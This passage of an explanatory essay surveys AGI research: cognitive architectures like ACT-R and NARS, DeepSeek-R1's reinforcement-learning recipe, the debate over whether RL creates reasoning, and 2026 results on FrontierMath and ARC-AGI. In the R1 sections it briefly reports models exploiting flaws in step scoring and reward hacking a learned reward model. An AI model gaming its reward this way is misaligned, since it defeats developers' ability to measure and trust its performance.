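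ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, also uses production rules, but its main purpose is to explain human thinking. Anderson criticized the GPS tradition for having no good account of practice or variation. A person may solve the same puzzle differently on two occasions, while a fixed procedure does the same thing every time.

ACT-R therefore adds numbers to the rules and facts. If several rules fit the situation, it estimates the costs and benefits of each and picks the one with the highest value. Facts are easier to recall if the system has used them often or recently. The standard formula for this part of a fact's strength is

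B = ln(Σ 1/√t)

where t is the time since each past use. A fact used once, four seconds ago, has a sum of 0.5. A fact used four times, each about 100 seconds ago, has a sum of 0.4, so it is slightly harder to recall.

The strongest evidence for the theory comes from teaching. Anderson's group used ACT*, the forerunner of ACT-R, to build computer tutors that break a skill into production rules and track which ones each student has learned. Anderson reports that the tutors greatly sped up learning in geometry proofs and programming. In 2014 the RAND Corporation published a large randomised trial of a commercial algebra course descended from these tutors. It found no significant benefit in the first year, but in the second year high-school students who used the course scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, enough to move a median student to about the 58th percentile. The trial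 tested the whole course, including its textbook and classroom methods, so it supports the theory only indirectly.

ACT-R remains an active project on Wang's list. Its researchers want a system that can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks, but they write a separate model for each task, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi or controlling an aircraft, and add assumptions specific to that task. The framework is general in the way a programming language is. Researchers have used it to model many tasks, but no single ACT-R model can perform all of them.

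### NARS and OpenCog Hyperon

Cyc, Soar and ACT-R mostly start from knowledge that people supply. Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, on the assumption that a system will never have enough knowledge or time. AIXI, by contrast, has unlimited computing power by definition.

Every statement in NARS has two numbers. Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the statement, and confidence is n/(n + 1), where n is the amount of evidence. One black raven gives "ravens are black" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. Nine black ravens out of ten give it a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91. New evidence can change either number, so NARS can revise any belief.

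NARS carries the uncertainty of premises into its conclusions. Suppose "robins are birds" has frequency 1 and "birds fly" has frequency 0.9, each with a confidence of 0.9. NARS multiplies the frequencies to get 0.9 for "robins fly", and multiplies all four numbers to get a confidence of about 0.73. Confidence falls quickly in long arguments. A chain of ten statements, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, ends at 0.35. Because time is limited, NARS prioritizes its tasks and works most on the urgent ones. It can give a rough answer early and improve it later.

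Around 2020, Wang and his collaborators worked with researchers at Cisco to build a traffic-monitoring system, one of the better-documented applications of NARS. A neural network detected vehicles and pedestrians in street video, and NARS reasoned about what they were doing and flagged dangers such as jaywalking. It was a practical demonstration in one setting. NARS is open-source and still under development. Wang's standard for generality is that a system can *try* any problem it can represent, so a system could meet it while failing most of the problems it tries. He acknowledges the criticism that this standard is vague and produces behaviour unlike a person's.

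OpenCog Hyperon, which Goertzel leads, combines logical inference, evolutionary search for programs and neural networks. These methods all read from and write to the Atomspace, a shared network of facts, patterns and programs. MeTTa, a programming language built for the project, lets programs in the Atomspace inspect and rewrite one another. Goertzel hopes the methods will help each other when one gets stuck. For example, when inference faces too many possible steps, a pattern that another method found could indicate which ones to try.

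That would directly address the combinatorial explosion if it worked broadly. Goertzel and his colleagues published the design in 2023 and released an alpha version of the software in 2024. The case for Hyperon still rests mostly on its design, because it has no well-known result on the scale of Soar's simulated air battle, and the older OpenCog system produced mainly prototypes, such as characters in virtual worlds.

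### How many AGI projects there are

These approaches now get much less attention than language models, but they are not rare. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries, including Cyc, Soar, ACT-R, NARS and OpenCog. Baum's first survey, in 2017, found 45 projects in 30 countries.

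The increase came almost entirely from a better search. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their new methods to 2017, they found 70 active projects in 36 countries. By 2020, 57 of those were still active, 13 had stopped, and 15 others had joined the list.

They looked for projects using conference proceedings, a specialist journal, web searches, the code-sharing site GitHub, the business database Crunchbase and suggestions from readers. They used only public information and searched mainly in English, and they regard 72 as a lower bound. They also kept a separate list of projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed no other sign of doing so, and the total depends on where they drew that line.

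The number of projects is a poor guide to where the effort goes, because the largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based brain-research projects. The survey also predates ChatGPT. Wang's list is more recent but isn't meant to be complete. It covers selected projects with ample technical publications and uses a single entry, ChatGPT, to represent all large language models.

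Fitzgerald and colleagues define AGI as AI that can "reason across a wide range of domains". This definition makes reasoning central, although many of the projects they counted centred on something else, such as simulating the brain.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and the reply to it

The best-known explanation for the decline of hand-built reasoning is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use growing amounts of compute overtakes the hand-built program. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more compute, and concluded that researchers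 should build in ways of discovering knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

Cyc fits this account well. Its knowledge grew with the hours its staff worked, while the compute available to its rivals grew exponentially. Handwriting and speech recognition fit too, because learned systems eventually succeeded at both tasks after Lighthill had found the results disappointing.

GPS fits Sutton's lesson less neatly, since it contained little knowledge and relied on search, one of the two methods he recommends. In 1973 the evidence seemed to favour the opposite lesson, because the programs with the most human knowledge were winning. Sutton can explain this, since he expects built-in knowledge to win at first. But when each step has ten options, a thousandfold increase in speed lets search alone look only three steps further ahead. Search scales well only when something narrows the options,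 and learning can do that without a person writing the rules. The lesson is therefore a stronger case for learning than for compute alone.

Sutton's essay also leaves open what a project has to build in before learning can work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of purely learned systems, argued in 2018 that AlphaZero was not the blank slate it appeared to be. Its designers had given it the rules of each game and a hand-written method for searching ahead through possible moves. That is much less than Cyc's millions of rules, so the example supports building in a little structure but only weakly supports building in a lot. Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks instead criticized the symbolic projects for neglecting perception and movement.

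In a 2023 paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus argued that language models are unreliable and can't show where their conclusions come from, whereas a symbolic system like Cyc can list every step of an argument and the source of each fact. This is a serious advantage in medicine or law, provided that the facts are right and the system has enough of them.

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining a language model with a formal reasoning system. The model would suggest new facts and rules for the formal system to store, and the formal system would check the model's answers. The proposal keeps explicit reasoning but uses learning for much of the work that made Cyc so expensive. It brought them much closer to Sutton's view that a general system should learn most of its knowledge.

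## Language models trained to reason

Language models have learned, by predicting text, much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff wrote down by hand. For several years, though, they did badly on problems that take many steps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic followed with similar models within months. All three companies use the same basic method, which is to train a network on text, get it to write out its reasoning, reward it for correct answers to checkable problems, and let it use more compute on each question.

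They publish few details of how they do this. The Chinese company DeepSeek has been much more open about its model R1, released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains the training step by step, including the attempts that failed.

### The recipe

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. The text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the network had seen many worked solutions before anyone trained it to reason. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and Guo and colleagues accept that the network may have learned from those indirectly.

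A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. A network does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, so a model that has to answer 17 × 24 immediately can do only a little calculation first. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, each step is easy, and it can read the partial results when it adds them to get 408. Researchers found in 2022 that models do much better on hard problems when the prompt includes a few worked examples, or even just the instruction "Let's think step by step".

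Reinforcement learning (RL) then changes the model itself. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program marks them right or wrong by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or by running tests on code. Training makes the chains of thought that led to correct solutions more likely, and nobody has to grade the individual steps.

The last ingredient is test-time compute. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain or by attempting a question many times and taking the most common answer. Voting helps much less when the attempts are poor. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, scored 9.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students. Voting over 64 attempts raised its score only to 13.4%, whereas R1 scored 79.8% with single attempts. Guo and colleagues point out that separate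 attempts can't build on one another, while a model writing one long chain can go back and fix a mistake.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo and colleagues first built R1-Zero, which they trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without worked examples from people. At each training step, they had the model attempt 32 questions 16 times each. They rewarded attempts for a correct final answer and for following the required format, which put the reasoning before the answer.

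They then compared each attempt with the others at the same question, using a number called the group-relative advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Suppose a group has four attempts, and the one correct attempt gets a reward of 1 while the other three get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempt and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

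If three of the four answers are right, each right answer gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Rare successes on hard problems and rare mistakes on easy ones therefore have a large effect. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. A problem far beyond the model's ability is therefore useless for training until the model solves it once.

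The method is crude because every token in a successful chain gets the same credit, including tokens in pointless reasoning steps. It works because, over many attempts, useful reasoning steps appear more often in successes than in failures. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, and voting over several attempts raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human contestant's score. Its chains of thought grew much longer, though the training did not reward length, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. During training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step.

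The starting network mattered a great deal. Guo and colleagues had earlier tried the same approach on networks with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models' longer answers became repetitive. Size was not the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter network specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after RL, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally tuned version of the same network.

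DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods. One scored each intermediate step, but steps were hard to define and check, and the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. The other was a tree search like AlphaZero's. A typical chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but a text has vastly more possible continuations, so DeepSeek faced the same combinatorial explosion that had defeated the General Problem Solver. In R1-Zero, learning narrows the options instead, and the model searches within its chain of thought.

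R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and alternated RL with training on selected answers. There were about 800,000 selected answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). These changes raised the AIME score only slightly, to 79.8%.

DeepSeek also used R1's solutions to train smaller models, a method called distillation. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME, while the same base model scored 47.0% when trained with RL instead. Copying a stronger model's reasoning therefore worked better than discovering it by trial and error, and it took less compute.

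### Whether training creates reasoning

A jump from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that RL gave the model a new ability or that it made an existing one more reliable. The difference matters to the claim that general reasoning is the central bottleneck, because if the ability already existed, large-scale text prediction had produced it and nobody needed to invent reasoning separately. If RL creates the ability, developers may be able to produce reasoning wherever they can check answers.

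Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model's chance of solving a problem on one try is p, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model, which has had only pretraining, has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test, while a tuned model has a 60% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

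| Tries | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 4 | 19% | 68% |
| 16 | 56% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

The tuned model is far more useful, since few users want to sort through 64 answers. But the base model can solve more of the problems if given enough tries, and it overtakes the tuned model at about 24.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions tuned by reinforcement learning, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The tuned models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its tuned version did. On AIME, a base model could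 solve nearly all the problems that its tuned version could. Distilled models solved more problems than their base model at every number of tries, which suggests that they had learned new ways of reasoning from their teacher.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would hit the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such questions, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME, where the samples were much smaller, the base model had one for five of six questions and the tuned model for four of six.

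Wen, Liu and colleagues still think that guessing explains much of the crossing (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). They counted a problem as solved only if both the answer and the chain of thought were correct, and used another language model to judge the chains. By this measure, a tuned 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. They checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, but the judge was a reasoning model and might favour chains that resemble its own. Guessing can't easily explain the programming results of Yue and colleagues, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

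Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only correct answers can improve a model's reasoning. Suppose 20% of the model's reasoning chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time while unsound ones do so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. In a large group, sound chains get an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning. The argument assumes that sound chains reach the right answer more often than unsound ones and that the model already produces some sound chains.

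*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, argues that earlier experiments were too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model regularly solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every try. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, but on some mathematics tests pass@k at high k still fell. The starting model had also learned from R1's solutions through distillation, so it wasn't a pure base model.

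A third reply accepts that the curves cross but attributes this to training too long on problems the model can already solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers typically sample about eight attempts per problem during training. A single success suggests a success rate of about one in eight, at which pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries, is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model produces and leave it unable to solve other problems it could solve before. In the paper's experiment, continuing from the fifth to the twentieth round of training on the same problems raised single-try success on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

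After this training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their method gives wrong answers a negative reward, so the model can learn from a problem it always fails, which it can't do with the group-relative advantage.

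However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each try would fail all 256 tries about 77% of the time. In principle, a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so "the base model could already do it" is always true if the number of tries is unlimited. It is more useful to ask whether the base model could solve the problem in a realistic number of tries.

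On long problems, the two sides may be describing the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps, so improving single steps can make previously inaccessible problems solvable. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. Training has added no new kind of step, but the model can now solve a problem that its base version would almost certainly have failed in any test.

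The evidence seems to best fit the view that pretraining supplies the steps and reinforcement learning (RL) makes them reliable enough to combine. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar consensus that RL mostly makes success more consistent on problems the base model already solves, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the first, more sceptical claim for arithmetic, where training changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of errors.

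Almost all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on the leading models because companies don't release their base models. Yue and colleagues thought that more RL, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known argument that reasoning models don't really reason. They worried that models had seen many competition problems in training, so they used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. These included the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle in which people must cross in pairs under certain rules.

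"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, compared reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with versions that answered without long reasoning. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much, even though the General Problem Solver could follow such a procedure in the 1950s.

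Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He later said that he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. But the paper correctly pointed out that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple had counted the models' failure to solve these impossible cases as a failure of reasoning.

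Lawsen also objected that the test required models to print every move. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2^n − 1 moves for n discs, or 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. When he instead asked for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, several models wrote a correct one. This objection only partly succeeds, because the models' accuracy had already collapsed at ten discs, where a solution takes roughly 10,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, well within Apple's limit of 64,000.

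A small, constant error rate could explain much of that collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle with seven discs in 28% of attempts and with ten discs in about 0.003%. These results would look like a sudden loss of reasoning even though the error rate per move had not changed. A constant error rate would not explain why the chains of thought became shorter.

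A Spanish group repeated two of the experiments later in 2025, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Once they removed the impossible cases, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at around eight discs, even when the researchers let them work in stages. Apple's result therefore supports a narrower claim, that models from early 2025 were bad at carrying out long procedures exactly. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs, and they too would probably prefer to write a program.

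### FrontierMath and the mathematics of 2026

Competition problems soon became too easy for the best models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had by then built FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest problems, in Tier 4, are research-level and can take specialists weeks to solve.

| Date | Best reported Tier 4 score | Model |
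|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | Best model at launch |
| January 2026 | 31% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| June 2026 | 88% | Claude Fable 5 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra |

The Decoder reported the January result in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and the June result in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Soon after its release, Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

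The scores are not strictly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. A model can't match a wrong answer key, so the corrections probably account for some of the rise. But if errors were as common in Tier 4 as in the whole benchmark, a perfect model could still have scored about 58% on the original version, far above the 5% that models scored. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. Anthropic's score of 88% suggests this access was not the main reason for the progress.

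FrontierMath checks final answers, but most of a mathematician's work consists of proofs. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems early in 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The company had reason to be careful after October 2025, when one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions in the literature.

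The claims of 2026 are much stronger. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results that an early version of its model Astra produced on long-standing problems. Another OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős in May. OpenAI supplied proofs of the ten results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics.

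Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results used earlier ideas without properly citing them. A proof checker can't detect this, because a proof can be valid without being new. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* as confirming that some attempts failed, though Brown added that the company hadn't spent much on each problem.

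On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a newer, unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it reported how many problems it had posed. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, there were about 4,000, and most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute. If each family answers roughly one problem, the model produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing for about 9% of them. That is a very high rate for open research problems, provided that the results are correct and new.

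Few of OpenAI's AI-written math papers have had independent review. OpenAI withdrew three the day after release because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians on how to release the work, but the panel has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

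A Lean proof makes a logical error very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that nobody had solved it before. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts, so it is unclear how much help the model had. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he would treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

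The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim in September that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians are right, the proof could be valid and still provide little evidence of what a model can discover without help.

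Epoch's next test avoids some of these difficulties. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a set of 68 significant Erdős problems that were open as of August 2026. Epoch has set the problems, their formal statements in Lean and the budget in advance. A company can't choose which attempts to count, and a computer can check whether a proof answers the stated problem.

### Problems without an answer key

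These successes depend on being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Guo and colleagues expected machines to surpass people at any task with an effective checker, and results in mathematics have largely matched that expectation. They also warned that RL would be hard to scale up for tasks like writing, where no reliable checker exists.

To reward R1 for helpful answers to general questions, DeepSeek trained another network to predict which of two answers was better. It used this network's scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of RL, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without giving better answers. The general training was still worthwhile. R1 scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, while R1-Zero scored only 24.7% despite being excellent at mathematics.

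Progress also varies among tasks that programs can check. Guo and colleagues did little RL on software engineering because running the tests took too long, and R1 improved less there. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* finds a smaller imbalance in newer models. Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to a combination of pretraining, RL and alignment work, so Astra's results can't show how much checkable rewards contributed.

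The value of a piece of mathematics also depends partly on things no program checks, such as whether the question was worth asking and whether other people can build on the answer. Lean would accept an argument that is hard to follow if its steps were valid. According to Information Age, one mathematician who tried to read OpenAI's solution to a favourite problem found it so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it away.

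## Unfamiliar puzzles as a test of reasoning

The mathematical results of 2026 came from models that had been trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, so they are weak evidence of how those models would reason about unfamiliar problems. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, designed a test of such reasoning several years before reasoning models existed.

### Chollet's measure

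In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using an ability that could also have been used to learn many other skills, but a chess program doesn't need that ability if its programmers supply the skill.

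His alternative rates a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills. Apart from weights for how valuable each task is and how likely each course of training is, a task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task before training, and experience is the new, relevant information it gets during training. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge or from the simplest program that fits its training. Chollet measures all three relative to the information in the shortest program that solves the task.

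Suppose two systems reach the same skill. One starts with 10% of the solution, gets another 20% from examples and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so its ratio is 0.6/0.3, or 2. The other starts with 80%, gets 10% from examples and faces a difficulty of 0.1, so its ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. By this measure, the first is 18 times as intelligent on this task, though a test of skill would rank them equal.

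Chollet also distrusts Legg and Hutter's preference for simplicity. In his example, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails if −0.1 is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. A system preparing for an uncertain future may therefore need to keep information that the simplest explanation of past data would discard. This objection applies only partly to AIXI, which also keeps longer hypotheses but gives them less weight.

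Chollet's definition of intelligence deliberately leaves out how much compute a system uses. Intelligence defined this way can't be calculated exactly, for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity can't. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, takes the sensible position that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence in the everyday sense, but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

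### Solving an ARC task

Chollet's practical answer was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. It is meant to hold priors and experience roughly constant, so that differences in score reflect the ability to generalise. Each task has about three examples, each a pair of grids of up to 30 × 30 coloured cells. The solver works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then applies the same change to a new grid. The answer must be the right size and have every cell correct. The original version allowed three tries.

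One of Chollet's tasks has the hidden rule "find the object that appears most often". The first example might show three large blue crosses, two small red squares and a green L on a black background, with a single blue cross as the output. The rule could then be to pick the blue shape, the cross, the largest shape or the most common one. The second example might show four small red squares around one large blue cross, with a red square as the output. Only picking the most common shape fits both examples. If the new grid has three green Ls, two crosses and a square, the answer is a grid just big enough for one green L. Guessing is impractical, because even a 3 × 3 grid can be coloured in a billion ways with the ten colours available.

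The tasks use no words or pictures of everyday things. They assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which includes knowing that objects persist, some things pursue goals, and small collections can be counted. Chollet wrote most of the tasks by hand and kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't solve them in advance.

### Program synthesis and its rivals

Chollet expected the solution to come from program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns every example input into its output. The first winner, in a 2020 competition with 913 teams, searched by brute force, using a library of hand-written operations. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning entry solved about 20% of the private tasks, and most serious entries took the same approach for the next three years.

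The combinatorial explosion limits this method, as it limited the General Problem Solver. With 100 basic operations, such as "rotate" or "keep the largest object", there are ten billion possible five-step programs. If a neural network could use the examples to always rank the right next operation among its top five guesses, only 3,125 programs would remain. Chollet and Mike Knoop, co-founders of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, started the company Ndea in 2025 to pursue this idea. Ndea hopes to combine the network's quick guesses with programs that a computer can run and check exactly. This is a plausible way to avoid the explosion, but other methods have produced the record scores so far.

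Test-time training adjusts a network's parameters on the examples in the task it is trying to solve. A task with three examples has too few to train on directly, so developers hide each output in turn and have the network predict it from the other two pairs. They then rotate, reflect and recolour the grids to make more exercises. Three hidden outputs in eight orientations give 24 exercises, and swapping colours gives thousands. A team using test-time training scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks in the 2024 competition, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) credits another team, MindsAI, with 55.5%.

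Small recursive networks also did surprisingly well. In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, about one hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek's R1. It starts with a rough answer and revises it by passing it repeatedly through the same network. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A copy trained on ARC's grid puzzles can't hold a conversation or add up a bill, so a system doesn't have to be general to get a respectable ARC score.

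Reasoning models overtook all of these on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". OpenAI had trained that version partly on ARC's public training tasks, and the run used 172 times as much compute as another that scored 75.7%. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that ARC tasks suit heavy use of compute unusually well, because a solver can try huge numbers of combinations and check each against the examples, whereas people often have to act in the world without testing their solution first.

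### The second version and the problem of practice

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but required solvers to reason in several steps, apply rules in sequence, and infer what symbols mean. A harder version of the earlier example might require the most common shape in a new colour, with a key in one corner showing which colour to use. More than 400 untrained people tested the tasks. They took about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version.

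| Test | Date | Score | System and reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% | Frontier reasoning model |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | 24% | NVARC, competition winner, $0.20 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% | Frontier reasoning model |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | Claude Opus 4.6, as rescored |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness, $26,098 a run |
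| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter, $18,817 a run |

NVARC, a team from Nvidia, used a 4-billion-parameter network with test-time training and large numbers of artificial practice tasks. ARC Prize reported its cost and score when the competition closed, but these figures are not directly comparable with those of the frontier models because competition entries run under tight compute limits.

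Practice tasks are also the main reason to doubt the 92.5%. A developer can have a model invent ARC-like tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the cycle. After millions of such tasks, little in the private set would be unfamiliar to the model, even if it had never seen any of that set. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened to both of the first two tests, intentionally or not.

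Their evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC stores its colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, though the prompt never mentioned ARC or its colour code. This shows that the model had learned about ARC, which is unsurprising because the public tasks had been online since 2019. It doesn't show whether Google trained on millions of imitations, or how much of the score came from practice. The foundation's report still describes modern models as excellent at reasoning, and credits the first two tests with detecting the improvement.

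### Games without instructions
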